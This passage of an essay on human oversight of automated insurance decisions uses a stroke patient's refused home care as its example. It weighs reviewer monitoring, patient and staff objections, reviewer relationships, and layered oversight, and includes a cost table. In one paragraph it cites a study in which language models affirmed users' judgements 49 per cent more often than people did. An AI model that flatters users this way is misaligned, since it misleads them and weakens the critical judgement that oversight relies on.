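Business Today's *The most underrated AI investment* recommends that employers track how often reviewers intervene and whether they treat similar cases consistently, but use the results to support reviewers, not punish them. The article offers no data, but its advice makes sense, because a reviewer who lost pay for every planted error she missed might start overturning anything that looked slightly odd. The law could require some testing of this kind. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and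 AI Act* argues for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control works, and warns that without such assessment, oversight could make things worse for the people affected.

### Letting patients and colleagues object

The stroke patient knows that her husband cannot lift her, so she can see that something is wrong with a letter that sends her home to him, without an alarm or a theory of fairness. Letting her contest the refusal therefore avoids the difficulty with escalation. It can also bring in facts missing from the record, such as a husband's drinking.

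For an appeal to work, the patient needs the real reason for the refusal and somebody who can change it quickly. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) proposes controllability, authority and contestability as tests of whether human involvement is substantive. He cites a report by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which says a person reviewing an automated decision should be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer needs the permission and practical power to act on that view in time. An appeals officer who could see only the five-point rule would fail these tests.

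Many patients will not appeal, and those who do may be healthier, better educated or less ashamed of what happens at home. The insurer could reduce this problem by accepting objections from the ward nurse or the hospital doctor. Before refusing, it could also ask the ward a single question, such as "Who will lift her at home?" This would take a minute and cover patients who would never write a letter. But the insurer would have to know which question to ask, so this works best for problems that earlier objections have already revealed.

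In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Isabella Banks (2026) argues that discussions of oversight focus too much on one person and one machine. She draws on Pakarinen and Huising, who describe expertise as something people produce through their dealings with each other, rather than a stock of knowledge each person holds. If they are right, a reviewer's ability to oversee a system depends on her relationships with other reviewers, the system's developers and the people her decisions affect.

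Banks worries that AI may weaken the relationships between professionals. A reviewer who receives a risk score that looks exact, or a fluent explanation, may stop asking colleagues what they think. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did, and users preferred the models that affirmed them more. Someone used to that much agreement may become less willing to hear criticism. The insurer could set aside an hour a week for reviewers to argue about a few decisions, perhaps using the moral exercises that Scantamburlo and colleagues propose.

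She also makes a more practical point, that professionals can help developers collect and correct data, monitor models and understand what an output means in their field. A reviewer who overturns the insurer's refusal in the stroke patient's case helps one household, but if she can also tell a developer that "lives with husband" doesn't show whether he can help, they can change the field for every later patient. The insurer has to give them a chance to talk, because a developer who sees only a list of overrides may treat them as noise.

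Banks offers a theory but does not test whether better relationships lead to better oversight. The study of agreeable language models did not examine professionals supervising automated decisions. The claim that expertise exists only in relationships also seems too strong. A reviewer who once nursed her father would understand something about lifting even if she worked alone. But she could still miss what a colleague would see, so Banks's proposal is worth trying. Grimon and Mills found that child-protection teams in Colorado did well when they discussed each family together, although that trial did not isolate the effect of discussion.

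### Cost, coverage and speed

Gaube and colleagues call oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In *error detection*, she identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. *Synergy* also requires her to trust the system when it is right. Escalation can provide handover, while sampled review and objections mostly provide error detection. Limits set in advance are instead meant to prevent the error.

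| Proposal | Cost | Moral problems it can catch | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | The committee's time, then little for each request | Those that somebody foresaw and could define | Before the decision |
| Escalation | Training data, then the reviewer's time for each flagged request | Mostly familiar kinds, including some that are hard to put into a rule | Before the decision, if flagged requests wait |
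| Sampled review with planted errors | A fixed amount of the reviewer's time | Any kind that is visible in the record and common enough to turn up | Days or weeks later, mainly for future patients |
| Objections by patients and colleagues | Rises with the number of objections | Any kind that somebody notices, including facts missing from the record | Usually after the refusal, for those who object |

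An insurer that used only advance limits and escalation would act early but keep missing problems nobody had anticipated. Samples and objections would reveal more kinds of problem, but only after patients had suffered from them. Gaube and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight that pass information to each other. They tried out a template for documenting these layers in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two people were officially responsible for oversight, so each might leave the work to the other. These exercises tested whether the template was practical, not whether the resulting oversight prevented harm.

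Combining the proposals also means dividing the reviewer's time among them. At six minutes each, she can review 80 requests a day. In the earlier invented example, she spends all 80 on escalated requests and corrects about seven unfair refusals. Suppose she instead reviews 60 escalated requests, 12 randomly chosen refusals and 8 objections. If the problem cases are spread evenly among the escalated requests, she now corrects about five unfair refusals among them, so one or two patients a day lose the help they would have had. But within about two weeks, her random sample will probably include the kind of unfair refusal that affects five patients a day unnoticed. If she recognises it and the committee writes a rule that catches even half of those patients, the insurer will correct more unfair refusals than before.
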